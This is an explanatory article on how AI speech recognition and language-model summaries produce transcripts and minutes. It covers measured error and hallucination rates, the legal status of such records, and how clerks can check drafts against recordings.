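# AI-Generated Transcripts and Minutes as Official Records and Legal Evidence

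## From recorded speech to an official record

AI-generated transcripts and minutes are written accounts of speech that software produces from a recording. Councils, company boards, hospitals and police forces now use software for much of the work that stenographers, clerks and secretaries used to do by hand, and some of its output becomes the official account of what people said or decided. The software sometimes adds, drops or alters words. How much harm these errors do depends on who checks the text, who approves it, which earlier versions survive, and how a court treats it if people later disagree about what happened.

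The everyday product is the AI notetaker, an application or device that uses speech recognition and large language models "to record, transcribe and summarize conversations" (Bussewitz, 2026, *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use*). People often call all of this "transcription", but Global Government Forum's *Transcribing trust* points out that the word may be a misnomer because many of the tools also summarise, write reports or support decisions. A transcript is meant to give the words spoken, in order. Minutes are a condensed account of a meeting's business and decisions, which the body that met normally approves. An AI summary is text, including draft minutes and draft reports, that a language model (software that generates text by predicting which words come next) writes from a transcript.

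### The stages of production

At an ordinary committee meeting, a microphone or video-call platform first produces an audio or video file. Only this file preserves the voices themselves, with their tone, pauses and interruptions. It is still incomplete, because a member far from the microphone may be inaudible and an audio file does not capture a nod.

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software then converts the sound into text. It cuts the audio into slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures the frequencies in each. A neural network uses these measurements to compute the most probable sequence of words. The result is a raw transcript, often with a timestamp for each word. Because the network also relies on patterns in which words usually follow one another, it tends to fill in unclear audio with a fluent guess.

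Next the software works out who was speaking, a step called speaker diarization. It compares the voices in successive stretches of audio, groups the stretches that sound alike and labels each group, for example as "Speaker 2". A person or the platform's list of participants supplies the names. The result is a transcript divided into speaker turns. A mistake at this stage can attribute a sentence to the wrong person even when every word is correct.

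*NYC Council hearing transcripts* (2026), from the civic-technology group BetaNYC, covers a single New York City Council hearing on 5 October 2026, which lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers and 830 speaker turns. The files include audio in two sizes, a table of turns, a timing for each word, captions and two transcripts, one unedited and one "clean verbatim". Clean verbatim usually leaves out hesitations and false starts, and the clean file is about 1.5 per cent smaller than the unedited one. BetaNYC tells readers to check the video before they quote from either transcript.

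Next, a language model receives the transcript, often with a template of headings, and writes a summary in new sentences. It normally works from the text alone, so a wrong word in the transcript can pass into the summary as fact. Social workers in Newcastle upon Tyne use a tool of this kind. According to Newcastle City Council's *Magic Notes*, the supplier transcribes and summarises their audio recordings to generate case notes.

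A person then edits the AI's unedited output, the first draft, to produce an edited draft. Britain's housing and local government ministry is developing a tool for housing officers, and MHCLG's *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026) commits the ministry to letting no AI-generated content into a case record without an officer's review. For company boards, *Generative AI tools in the boardroom?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, recommends checking for omissions, misattributions and lost context as well as plain errors. An edited draft can look just like one that a person wrote from scratch. Partly for this reason, the Maryland Department of Information Technology's *AI Governance Card* says state staff should not erase the "Created by AI" mark at the end of summaries and transcripts.

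The final stage is approval, which produces the approved minutes, sometimes signed. Every automated stage after the first uses the previous stage's output as its input. The human editor can go back to the recording, but only if someone has kept it.

### One exchange, four accounts

Suppose that a town's parks committee is discussing a worn footbridge. (The example is invented.) The chair asks the town's engineer, Mr Lind, whether to close it. Lind answers, "I can't recommend closing it before the inspection." The chair says that they had better hold off, then, and come back to it in June. Nobody objects. The meeting leaves four accounts:

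| Artefact | The engineer's advice | The committee's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Cannot recommend closing before the inspection | Put off to June |
| Transcript | Can recommend closing before the inspection | Put off to June |
| AI summary | Recommends closing before the inspection | Close the bridge now, review in June |
| Approved minutes | No mention | Put off to June |

The ASR software missed the end of one word. The usual measure of such mistakes is the word error rate (WER), the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words spoken. One wrong word in Lind's eight-word sentence gives a WER of 12.5 per cent. In an hour-long meeting of about 9,000 words, the same mistake adds about 0.01 percentage points. WER counts every wrong word equally, whether the software inserts a stray "the" or confuses "can't" with "can".

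The language model then wrote down a decision that nobody had made. Text in a transcript or summary that corresponds to nothing in the recording is called a hallucination. The clerk, who had been in the room, corrected the decision and left out the advice, which is often omitted from minutes.

In May a plank gives way and an injured walker sues the town. The approved minutes are correct but omit the advice. In the transcript, the committee appears to have ignored its own engineer. Only the recording has Lind's actual words. Lawyers expect such disputes. White & Case's *When every word is recorded*, an alert from another law firm, describes how versions of one meeting can differ in language, attribution and tone, and how an opponent or regulator may rely on whichever is more detailed. Clifford Chance gives a boardroom example. Many countries require employers to inform or consult staff representatives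 about large workforce changes, and an AI record that wrongly reports a decision while the directors are still weighing their options could trigger that duty too early.

### What makes a text official

An official record is the account that is authoritative under a law, a rule or an organisation's own decision. Its status does not depend on who or what typed the words, so a machine's draft can become minutes once the people with authority to do so adopt it. Accuracy alone does not make a text official, which is why even a secretary's faithful shorthand notes were never minutes.

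A vote is often what makes a record official, and it can be very quick. Red Tape Recordings' *City of St. Marys Council Meeting 08-24-2026* (2026) is a web page with the automatic captions of one American council's meeting. Forty seconds in, the presiding officer mentions that members have a copy of the last meeting's minutes, asks for questions and calls for a motion to accept the minutes. The vote comes about 12 seconds later. The publisher cautions that it has not reviewed the captions for accuracy and that readers should not treat them as a verbatim record. The captions preserve far more of the August meeting than its minutes probably will, but they have no official standing.

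Elsewhere, a signature or a certificate has the same effect. Under section 249 of the UK's Companies Act 2006, minutes of a directors' meeting that the chair has authenticated are evidence of what happened at it. Under section 753(b) of title 28 of the United States Code, a transcript certified by a federal court reporter is prima facie correct, meaning it is treated as correct until somebody shows otherwise. A statute can also require a record to be kept, as section 248 of the Companies Act does for directors' minutes.

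Where no law settles the status of an AI transcript, an organisation can decide it for itself. ATIS, an American telecommunications standards body, states in its *AI Notetaking Policy* (2026) that "AI notes and transcripts are tools, not official records". Clifford Chance advises companies to adopt a similar written policy and to approve the minutes expressly, as the official record, at the next meeting. Many organisations have not yet done this. *Equipping Governance Professionals to Lead AI Conversations* (Dotto, 2026) reports on 16 roundtables that the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland held with 61 participants, mostly people who run boards and their paperwork. The participants did not agree on whether an AI transcript is working material or a formal record.

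### Accuracy, keeping and admissibility

A transcript or set of minutes raises three separate questions: whether the text is accurate, whether the organisation must keep it, and whether a court will admit it as evidence. People confuse these questions because the answer to all three is usually yes for well-kept minutes. The footbridge papers show how easily the answers can differ.

The town may have to keep the AI summary even though it is wrong about the decision. State law governs the town's records, but the federal rules illustrate the reasoning. Under the Federal Records Act, a record is information that an agency makes or receives in connection with public business and preserves, or should preserve, as evidence of its activities or because the information is valuable. The National Archives memorandum *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*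 (21 August 2026) applies that definition to AI. An AI meeting summary is likely to be a federal record if it circulates to other employees or serves as the official meeting record. Notes that an employee makes as a reminder and never circulates are likely not to be records. The factors include use in official business, reliance in decisions and the agency's control over the material, but not accuracy.

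A statement like ATIS's therefore settles which version the organisation stands behind, but not whether it must keep the others or whether an opponent can obtain them in a lawsuit. The National Archives limits its memorandum to records management and leaves e-discovery, the exchange of electronic documents in litigation, to other rules. Admission in court is also a separate matter. A judge can admit a transcript that the jury then disbelieves, or exclude an accurate one because nobody can show where it came from.

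Three legal terms are relevant to the second question. A retention schedule sets how long an organisation keeps each class of record and what then happens to it. Under its schedule, the town might keep approved minutes permanently and delete the audio once the committee has approved them. Such rules are often missing for AI-generated meeting data. In the survey that Dotto reports, 36 of 73 respondents had no policy. A legal hold is an instruction to suspend deletion because the organisation expects litigation or an investigation. When the walker's lawyer writes to the town, the town's attorney tells the clerk to switch off automatic deletion and save the recording, the transcript and the summary. An audit trail is a log of who or what created, changed, viewed or deleted a record, and when. Here, it might show when the clerk replaced "agreed to close" with "deferred to June".

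In court, authentication means showing that evidence is what the party offering it says it is. If the walker offers the audio file, the clerk can testify that she started the recorder and that this is the file it made. Her testimony identifies the file but doesn't show whether anyone at the meeting was right about the bridge.

Hearsay is a statement made outside the present hearing and offered to prove that what it says is true. If the minutes of an earlier meeting include the line "The contractor finished the repairs on 2 March", that line is hearsay when the town offers it to prove that the contractor finished on that date. The town could also offer it only to show that the committee had heard about the repairs. That use is not hearsay, because the committee had heard about them even if the contractor was lying. American courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies. The most relevant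 exception here is the business-records exception, Rule 803(6) in the federal courts, which admits hearsay in records that an organisation routinely makes and keeps, if certain conditions are met. For example, the town could offer its inspectors' log of monthly checks of the bridge without calling every inspector to testify.

### How widely organisations use the tools

English councils provide some of the most complete figures on AI use, but hardly any of these figures cover minutes separately. The Local Government Association surveyed councils from December 2024 to February 2025 for its *State of the sector* (2025). Of the councils that replied, 95 per cent were using or exploring AI. Among those, 84 per cent had applied it to corporate functions, a category that combines meeting minutes with human resources, procurement, finance and cyber security, so the figure is at best an upper limit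 for minutes. Only a third of councils replied, and the association warns against treating them as typical.

*AI in Local Government* (Fenning, 2026) reviews 101 case studies from UK local government and finds that note-taking, transcription and translation are the most common uses of AI, although councils choose which projects to publicise. In social care, 85 local authorities use AI transcription, according to Ada Lovelace Institute research cited in CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The same page reports that 98 per cent of general practitioners have access to such a tool, though this figure measures availability, not use. The government's earlier tool, Minute, was piloted with 22 councils, and MHCLG wants the tool's successor to reach about 1,000 users in at least 12 councils by the end of the financial year. In the United States, more than 450 municipalities use ClerkMinutes to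 draft minutes, according to the supplier's count in Smart Cities Dive.

Companies are more cautious, at least at board level. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) surveyed American corporate secretaries and in-house lawyers in March and April 2026. Of 87 respondents at public companies, 47 per cent worked for a company that did not expressly support AI in board and committee work. The survey included no question about minutes. Below board level, use is more casual. In a survey of 1,000 full-time professionals by Software Finder, a software marketplace with a commercial interest in the result, 19 per cent used AI to take meeting notes. The share was 26 per cent among hybrid workers and 13 per cent among those who work in person, according to TechRadar's *Younger workers are skipping meetings*.

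Some AI use also happens outside official policy. Of the 73 governance professionals who answered the question in Dotto's survey, 49 reported that colleagues used public AI tools without authorisation, and 17 of those 49 respondents said this happened frequently. An organisation where this happens may have meeting transcripts it does not know about.

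## How false words enter transcripts and minutes, and how often

Researchers have measured the errors that each automated stage introduces, including misheard words, invented words, words attributed to the wrong speaker and misleading summaries. Their studies count different things, so a rate of 1 per cent in one can be compatible with a rate of 80 per cent in another.

### What the word error rate counts

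To calculate a WER, researchers line up the software's transcript with a reference, normally a careful human transcript of the same recording. With S, D and I for the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N for the number of words in the reference:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a treasurer says, "The board did not approve the second payment", which is eight words. One recogniser outputs "The board did approve the second payment", deleting one word, so its word error rate (WER) is 1/8, or 12.5 per cent. Another outputs "A board did not approve that second payments", substituting three words, so its WER is 3/8, or 37.5 per cent. The second transcript's WER is three times as high, but a reader would still learn from it that the board withheld its approval, while the first transcript states the opposite of what the treasurer said.

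The WER can exceed 100 per cent because insertions have no upper limit. If a speaker says only "Okay" and the software writes "Thank you for watching", one substitution and three insertions give a WER of 400 per cent. For a silent clip, N is zero and the WER is undefined, so researchers who test recognisers on silence report the share of clips for which the software produced text.

Small mishearings like the treasurer's do occur. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested two speech recognisers from the chip company Nvidia. One transcript had "you know" where the speaker had said "no", and another turned a dinosaur into a "diamond sword". A reader will probably notice the second error, but the first is harder to spot because "you know" is common in ordinary speech.

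A good average word error rate (WER) can also hide errors in names and numbers. In *OSynth*, Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) used language models to write fictional meetings and synthetic voices to perform them, so they knew exactly what each character had said. They work for Otter.ai, which sells a notetaker. On 238 of these meetings, a system built from OpenAI models had a WER of 16.2 per cent but recovered only 68 per cent of the numbers and dates. A system built from Google's Gemini models had a WER of 9.9 per cent and recovered 96 per cent.

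The researchers then gave both systems the slides, emails and voice samples that a real office might have. The OpenAI system now recovered 88 per cent of the numbers, including a payment-message code, "pacs.008", that it had earlier written as "PAX eight", but its WER fell by less than two percentage points. The test used synthetic voices, which are steadier than real ones, and Porada and colleagues do not claim that their figures carry over to natural recordings. But in natural recordings too, numbers make up a small share of the words in a meeting, so correcting them barely changes the WER.

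### Words that nobody spoke

The most closely studied source of invented text is Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released for free in 2022 and that many other products use. Its encoder turns the sound into a numerical description. Its decoder then writes the transcript one word or part of a word at a time, each time computing what is most likely to come next given the sound and the text so far.

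When speech is clear, the sound largely determines the words Whisper writes. During a pause, or while a fan hums, the sound gives Whisper's decoder almost nothing to go on. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) explains that the decoder then relies on its knowledge of which words usually follow one another, and writes a fluent sentence. Whisper also estimates the probability that a clip contains no speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) points out that this estimate comes from the same decoder, so it is not an independent check.

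Loops have a related cause. The decoder uses the text it has already written to predict the next phrase, and sometimes the most likely next phrase is the same one again. Zolkepli made 1,440 clips in which a sound or word recurred a known number of times. In the worst 5 per cent of clips, Whisper's faster version, turbo, wrote at least 18 times as many repetitions as the clip contained. The larger version, large-v3, did not have this problem at that threshold. Editors can at least spot loops easily.

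*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large outside test for invented text in Whisper's transcripts. In April and May 2023, the researchers ran 13,140 clips through Whisper, averaging about 10 seconds each. The clips came from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Invented text tends to change from one run to the next, so the researchers transcribed the clips twice, looked for long differences between the two versions and checked those passages by hand.

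Researchers found invented phrases or sentences in the transcripts of 187 clips, or 1.4 per cent. One transcript added the sentence "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter" to a speaker's remark about bread and peanut butter. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38 per cent contained something the researchers considered harmful, such as violence, a made-up name or illness, or a link to a website. The true rate of invention was probably higher, because the method missed any invented text that was the same in both transcripts of a clip.

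The journalists Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* that a University of Michigan researcher had found hallucinations in eight of every ten public-meeting transcripts he inspected. This informal count is much higher than the clip study's 1.4 per cent, but the two are compatible because a meeting transcript covers far more audio than a clip. An hour of audio contains 360 ten-second clips, so if 1.4 per cent of them had invented text, an hour-long transcript would contain about five inventions, and a transcript with none would be rare.

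OpenAI later reduced the problem. When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 clips in December 2023, only 12 still produced hallucinations. They also ran the clips through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, found no comparable hallucinations, and concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. The comparison favoured the other services because it used clips on which Whisper had already failed.

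Newer evidence shows that other companies' recognisers also invent text. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) ran seven recognisers, four versions of Whisper and three from Nvidia, on recordings of company earnings calls, then selected the clips on which the transcripts disagreed most. Two paid annotators listened to each clip, and a third settled their disagreements. The annotators marked text as a hallucination only if it sounded like nothing in the audio, so mishearings were not counted.

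Hallucination rates on the resulting 3,611 clips ranged from 21.4 per cent for the best recogniser to 43.8 per cent for the worst, with Nvidia's three between 30 and 34 per cent. Because the researchers deliberately chose difficult clips, these figures do not measure how often hallucinations occur in ordinary use. The WER detects hallucinations poorly, as some occurred in clips with a WER of only 6.25 per cent, or one wrong word in sixteen.

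Many of the hallucinations were very short. On average, ten phrases accounted for 55 per cent of a recogniser's hallucinations, and the most common across the seven recognisers included "thank you", "okay", "yeah" and "yes". A stray "yes" would do no harm in most recordings, but in a record of a meeting it might directly follow a question from the chair and look like consent. Barański and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o mini to grade the severity of each hallucination. Even for the three recognisers with the mildest errors, it rated more than a quarter as severe, meaning they contradicted or changed what the speaker meant.

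### Tests on clips without speech

Meetings have stretches in which nobody speaks, for example while members read a paper or fill in a ballot. The correct transcript of such a stretch is blank. Two studies from September 2026 tested Whisper large-v3 on clips of this kind, with very different results:

| Study | Clips | Number of clips | Whisper's no-speech filter | Clips with false text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
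| Zolkepli | Quiet room noise | 42 | Off | 61.9% |
| Zolkepli | Music | 600 | Off | 97.0% |
| Zolkepli | Other sounds | 1,168 | Off | 89.9% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Environmental sounds | 800 | On | 44.3% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | City sounds | 8,732 | On | 76.1% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Mixed sounds | 8,621 | On | 21.4% |

Much of the difference probably comes from the filter. OpenAI's own software for running Whisper discards the text if the estimated probability of no speech is high enough. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala left this filter on. Zolkepli tested the model without it, because some software that companies use to run Whisper at scale lacks it. Both studies took clips for the "other" and "mixed" sets from FSD50K, a public sound library, but they did not select the same clips. The rate was about 90 per cent without the filter and 21 per cent with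 it.

The error rate also depends on the choice of sounds, ranging from 21 to 76 per cent with the filter on, and on what counts as an error. The first three rows count only clips that produced words. If a lone full stop also counts, all three rates become 100 per cent. An earlier test, cited by Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, found false text on 40.3 per cent of non-speech clips. That result is compatible with the newer ones, since the same recogniser can leave silence blank in one product and fill it with text in another.

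Unlike these collections, AMI consists of meetings, recorded with distant microphones. Zolkepli searched 8,000 AMI clips for long repetitions and for words where a separate voice detector found no speech. The search found 235 such clips, or 2.9 per cent, compared with 0.05 per cent for recordings from a parliament and 55 per cent for noisy YouTube soundtracks. This method cannot find a sentence invented in the middle of real speech, so the true rate in those meetings is probably higher.

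### Distant microphones and wrong speakers

Whisper large-v3 has a WER of 3.5 per cent on a standard test of people reading audiobooks. Real meetings are much harder to transcribe. In *Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?*, Vispute, Mishra and Saxena (2026) tested current commercial recognisers on 129 office meetings recorded with one distant microphone. About 30 per cent of the speech overlapped, and WERs ranged from 30 to 39 per cent. *Rethinking Meeting Effectiveness* (2026) reports a similar WER of 32 per cent on meeting audio for Whisper large-v3, which is free software.

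Vispute and colleagues also used a stricter version of the WER, which counts a correctly recognised word as an error if it appears under the wrong speaker's name. It groups the words by speaker label, matches the labels to the real speakers in whichever way produces the fewest errors, and then counts wrong words as before. On this measure, the error rate of the best service, ElevenLabs, rose from 30 to 34 per cent, while Deepgram's rose from 32 to 55 per cent.

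Overlapping speech is one reason. Several of the services give each word or segment a single speaker and cannot show that two people were talking at once. If a member calls out "no" while the chair is talking, the word can disappear or end up in the chair's turn. Software that tries to recognise the same voices from one meeting to the next can also count one person as several. The 129 meetings had 12 participants in all, but two of the commercial systems divided them into more than 70 people. Vispute and colleagues did this work at Foyer, which entered its own system in the comparison, but the weaknesses they report in rival systems are specific enough for others to check.

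Errors about speakers matter most when the record assigns someone a task. In the synthetic meetings of Porada and colleagues, the OpenAI system assigned 49 per cent of action items to the right person when it had only the audio. The Gemini system assigned 7 per cent correctly, but under a stricter rule requiring an exact match of names, so the two figures are not comparable. With lists of names and samples of each voice, the rates rose to 69 per cent for OpenAI and 63 per cent for Gemini. One task belonging to a character called Devon Ashby had been assigned first to "Bevan" and then to "Devin", neither of whom existed.

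### What a summary adds, omits and hardens

A summary can be wrong even when the transcript is perfect. The language model selects what matters, combines remarks from different people and rewrites them, and it can easily lose qualifications in the process. If a member says "we could maybe find forty thousand", the draft minutes may record a commitment of £40,000. If the summary changes the order of remarks, an objection to a first proposal might look like an objection to the amended one. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a scheme for classifying errors in summaries of conversations, counts a wrong sequence of turns as a form of hallucination.

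*Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) studied these errors separately from mishearings. The Microsoft researchers gave three OpenAI models the transcripts of 20 design, research and parliamentary meetings. Another AI system then asked the models questions that a participant might ask, learned which kinds they answered poorly, and asked more of those. A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and for completeness, and a score of 3 or less on either counted as a failure.

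The failure rates were 5.2 per cent for GPT-5.2-chat, 10.1 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 15.3 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. These rates overstate everyday failure, because the system searched for difficult questions. In a smaller comparison, it found failures in 7.1 per cent of answers when it searched and 2.9 per cent when it chose the type of question at random. In a separate check, the judge caught only 81 per cent of known failures.

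Overconfident paraphrase made up 27.3 per cent of the failures, unjustified quantification (such as "most members agreed" when only two had spoken) 16.9 per cent, and attribution to the wrong speaker 16.0 per cent. The distinctive failure of GPT-5.2-chat, the most capable of the three models, was inventing action items. Parliamentary transcripts, the closest to a council meeting, produced the fewest failures but the largest share of severe ones. An editor of formal minutes might therefore find few errors and still need to check carefully for serious ones.

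Zhong, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline*, scored whole summaries of 114 meetings, including 34 city council meetings. They work for Cisco, which makes the Webex meeting platform. The best of three models scored 0.942 for coverage and 0.886 for completeness. A different model had the highest mean score for accuracy, only 0.583, but the differences in accuracy between models were not statistically significant. The reference summaries were mostly the work of language models, so these scores are better for comparing models than for estimating how much of a summary is false.

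The same paper includes rare data from a product in use. In a 30-day export covering 2,178 Webex meetings, 254 transcripts, or 12 per cent, met the company's rule for flagging poor quality and heavy noise. The share of users giving the AI notes a thumbs-up rose from about 69 to 81 per cent over two months. That rise does not show that the notes became more accurate, because users who miss an error may still give a thumbs-up.

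Researchers have studied medical notes more closely than minutes. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial products that draft doctors' notes. AI reviewers proposed thousands of possible errors in the 565 notes, and other AI reviewers had instructions to reject every one they reasonably could. By this strict standard, 31.3 per cent of the notes contained at least one error. Excluding invented identities and dates, which access to the patient's file might have prevented, the figure was 24.8 per cent. Two clinicians checked separate samples and agreed with 32 of 33 findings.

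Two of the products wrote up telephone calls as physical examinations. In one consultation, the doctor said that an examination was impossible over the phone, but the note still described the patient's rash under the physical examination heading. Two products also recorded a treatment as given after the doctor had explicitly taken it back. A similar error in minutes would be recording a withdrawn motion as carried.

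The claim in the study's title depends on how strict the reviewers were. Fox and colleagues had one AI reviewer check a sample of proposed errors, and it upheld 9.3 per cent of them under a strict instruction and 79.0 per cent under a lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28 and 97 per cent of the sampled notes contained an error. A supplier's accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the supplier explains what its reviewers counted as an error.

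People also make mistakes in notes. Fox and colleagues cite a study from a supplier of AI note-taking software in which reviewers found hallucinations in 31 per cent of AI notes and 20 per cent of physicians' notes for the same consultations. The supplier had an interest in the result, but the comparison with human-written notes is useful, and studies of AI minutes seldom include one.

### Whose speech suffers most

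Speech recognisers make more errors with some speakers than with others. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), an earlier study led by Koenecke, tested recognisers from five large American companies on interviews. The average word error rate was 35 per cent for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers. The recognisers have changed since then, so the size of the gap may have too. Vispute and colleagues do not break down their 2026 results by dialect.

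The effect of foreign accents was less clear in the tests by Sayed and colleagues. The two Nvidia recognisers had word error rates of 5.7 and 7.2 per cent respectively on accented English, and 7.9 and 7.1 per cent on clean recordings from another collection. But the accented clips were much shorter and contained different sentences, so the comparison does not rule out an effect of accent. A distant microphone roughly doubled the error rates on the clean recordings.

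When software transcribes people with speech disorders, it can invent sentences as well as mishear words. In *Careless Whisper*, 1.7 per cent of clips from speakers with aphasia had hallucinations, compared with 1.2 per cent for the control group. The gap remained when the researchers compared people of similar age, sex, race and education. Speakers with aphasia pause more, which leaves more gaps for the decoder to fill. On average, 41 per cent of a clip from these speakers contained no detectable voice, against 15 per cent for the control group. Koenecke and colleagues suggest that very old people and non-native speakers might face the same problem, though they did not test this.

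Error rates differ most between languages. Zolkepli tested Whisper large-v3 on 58 languages using the character error rate, which applies the WER formula to characters instead of words. The rate was about 1 per cent for Spanish, Italian and Dutch, but over 140 per cent for Somali, Khmer and Amharic. A resident who addresses a council in Somali may therefore get a transcript almost unrelated to what she said.

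### Detecting errors automatically

If software could reliably mark the doubtful passages, an editor could check only those against the recording. Barański and colleagues tested several detectors on their difficult clips and scored them by F1, which combines precision (the share of warnings that are correct) with recall (the share of hallucinations detected). Their own extension of an existing method had the best F1, 56.1 per cent, compared with 53.1 per cent for the original method. Nearly half of the extension's warnings were false alarms, and it missed about four hallucinations in ten. Two general-purpose language models did worse, even though they had the correct transcript to compare with.

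Simpler methods of detecting invented text can also flag ordinary mistakes and real speech. Sayed and colleagues used a rule that mainly flagged transcripts sharing no sequence of four words with the reference. Only 1 of the 185 transcripts flagged for one recogniser was a fluent invention, and 8 of 116 for the other. Most of the rest were ordinary mistakes in short sentences. A list of banned phrases can catch "Thank you for watching", but people in meetings also say "thank you" and "yes", and a filter that uses only the text cannot separate real uses from invented ones.

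Another approach is to change the recogniser so that it writes less over silence. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala adjusted Whisper's internal calculations and reduced the average rate of false text on non-speech clips from 31.3 to 3.7 per cent. However, the change also made Whisper reject between 0.4 and 10 per cent of clips containing speech, depending on the version and the test. Zolkepli found the same trade-off in a Malaysian version of Whisper, which wrote words on only 17 per cent of silent clips but recovered just 41 per cent of short spoken phrases, compared with 70 per cent for the original.

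As a remedy, Zolkepli trained Whisper on both silent clips and recordings of a synthetic voice speaking the phrases that are commonly invented. The best version wrote words for 2.4 per cent of silent clips and transcribed 83 per cent of the spoken phrases, but it became less accurate in other languages. The trade-off between preventing invented words and keeping real ones matters for minutes because a missing "no" is harder to notice than a strange sentence. Omissions are also hard to catch in summaries. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), language models that check medical notes can verify what a note contains but tend to overlook what it leaves out.

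None of these studies measures how often false words survive into approved minutes. To find out, researchers would have to compare recordings of many real meetings line by line with the first drafts and final versions of the minutes. Some suppliers make this impossible. Burke and Schellmann reported that Nabla erased the original audio from its medical tool, which had by then transcribed an estimated seven million visits. The studies also do not show how often a wrong speaker label changes a recorded decision, or whether speakers whom the recogniser mishears more often also fare worse in the summary.

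## Checking and approving a draft

A wrong word in a draft stays there unless a reader notices it. The clerk or secretary who edits the first draft has the best chance of noticing it, because the meeting is recent and the recording usually still exists. A member who reads the minutes weeks later has little except memory to compare them with.

### The order of a review

Someone who attended the meeting and understands its business should review the draft first. *Effective Board Minutes and the Use of AI* (2025), a joint statement by the AICD and the Governance Institute of Australia, gives this job to a governance professional such as the company secretary. The chief executive, the chair and the board then review the draft. The statement also advises companies to limit or switch off the automatic circulation of summaries and transcripts, which can otherwise reach directors before anyone has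 checked them.

A reviewer can compare the draft with memory, notes or the audio. Reviewers will often notice from memory that a draft records a decision nobody made, but they remember exact sums and conditions poorly. The secretary's own notes are more precise and don't share the software's mistakes, so it is sensible to keep taking them even when software records the meeting, as the joint statement recommends. The audio contains every audible word. It is slow to play, but timestamps let a reviewer jump to a passage. A transcript is a weak check on a summary because both may contain the same misheard word.

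Reviewers seldom have time to give every sentence equal attention, so they should begin with the words that people will act on:

| Check first | Typical error | Best check |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and decisions | A decision that nobody made, or a withdrawn motion recorded as carried | The chair's closing words on the item |
| Names | A task assigned to the wrong person | The attendance list, then the audio |
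| Sums and dates | A suggested figure recorded as a commitment | The meeting papers, then the audio |
| Negations | A missing "not" or "no" | The audio |
| Conditions | A missing "if", "unless" or "subject to" | The audio |

To find omissions, the reviewer has to start from the agenda and the notes and look for each decision in the draft, because rereading the draft alone does not reveal what is missing. Clifford Chance also warns against relying on AI-generated action lists without verification. The Microsoft tests showed that models sometimes invent action items.

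Reviewers need to be careful when checking a draft against the meeting papers. The joint statement notes that a language model given the board papers may follow management's recommendation and miss the directors' objections to it. A reviewer who compares that draft with the same papers will find that they agree. It is worth playing back the parts of the recording where the board questioned or departed from management's proposals.

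The chair can make all this easier during the meeting by stating each motion and its result aloud. *Minutes of directors' meetings* (Hogan-Doran and Gration, 2025), a legal opinion by two Australian barristers, quotes a judge's warning about chairs who say "I think we are all agreed on that" and move on. The judge wanted each director's support, opposition or abstention to be clear enough to record. Such a vague phrase also gives software little to work with, because it contains no names or count. The Chartered Governance Institute's *What are minutes and why do we need them* (2024) tells minute-takers to ask for clarification during the meeting when they need it.

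Corrections should remain visible until the body has approved the text. One practical method is to use tracked changes and mark each important one with the editor's initials and the time in the recording, for example "agreed to close" replaced by "deferred to June (41:10, AK)". Where the audio is unclear, "[inaudible]" is better than a guess. Comments should be neutral in tone, because Hogan-Doran and Gration warn that directors' comments on circulated drafts are likely to be available to an opponent in litigation and admissible in court. Some police software forces officers to edit a draft before they file it, but an edit does not prove that anyone compared the text with the recording.

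### How much of the recording to play

Playing back a 90-minute meeting takes 90 minutes, so a busy clerk may prefer to check a sample. But a sample can achieve little, as simple arithmetic shows.

A 90-minute meeting contains 540 ten-second clips. Suppose that each clip independently has a 1 per cent chance of having invented text in its transcript. On average, about five clips would have invented text (540 × 0.01). The chance that none would is about 0.4 per cent (0.99 to the power of 540).

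Now suppose there are exactly five errors and the clerk plays a random tenth of the clips, which takes nine minutes. She has a 90 per cent chance of missing any one error, so her chance of missing all five is about 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, she must play about 45 per cent of the recording, or 40 minutes. This is the share *s* for which (1 − *s*)⁵ = 0.05. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching all five, she must play 99 per cent.

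The 1 per cent rate is close to the one that Koenecke and colleagues found for Whisper in spring 2023, partly on speech from people with aphasia. Newer software on ordinary speech may do much better. The researchers' own retest later that year implies a rate of about 0.1 per cent, if none of the clips that they did not retest had become worse. The table compares the two rates:

| | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% |
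|---|---|---|
| Expected clips with invented text | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Chance that there are none | 0.4% | 58% |
| Number assumed in the rows below | 5 | 1 |
| Chance that a random 10% sample misses them all | 59% | 90% |
| Share to play for a 95% chance of catching at least one | 45% | 95% |

At the lower rate, most transcripts of this length have no invented text. But finding a single invention is harder than finding at least one of five, so the clerk would have to play nearly the whole recording to be confident of catching it.

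The assumption that clips are independent is also doubtful, because inventions tend to cluster in pauses and noise. This does not affect a sample of scattered clips, but a clerk who plays one continuous nine-minute stretch could miss a whole cluster. She can also look for inventions where they cluster, by playing pauses for which the transcript shows words. The calculation also assumes that she recognises every invention she hears, and it leaves out mishearings, words attributed to the wrong speaker and errors in the summary.

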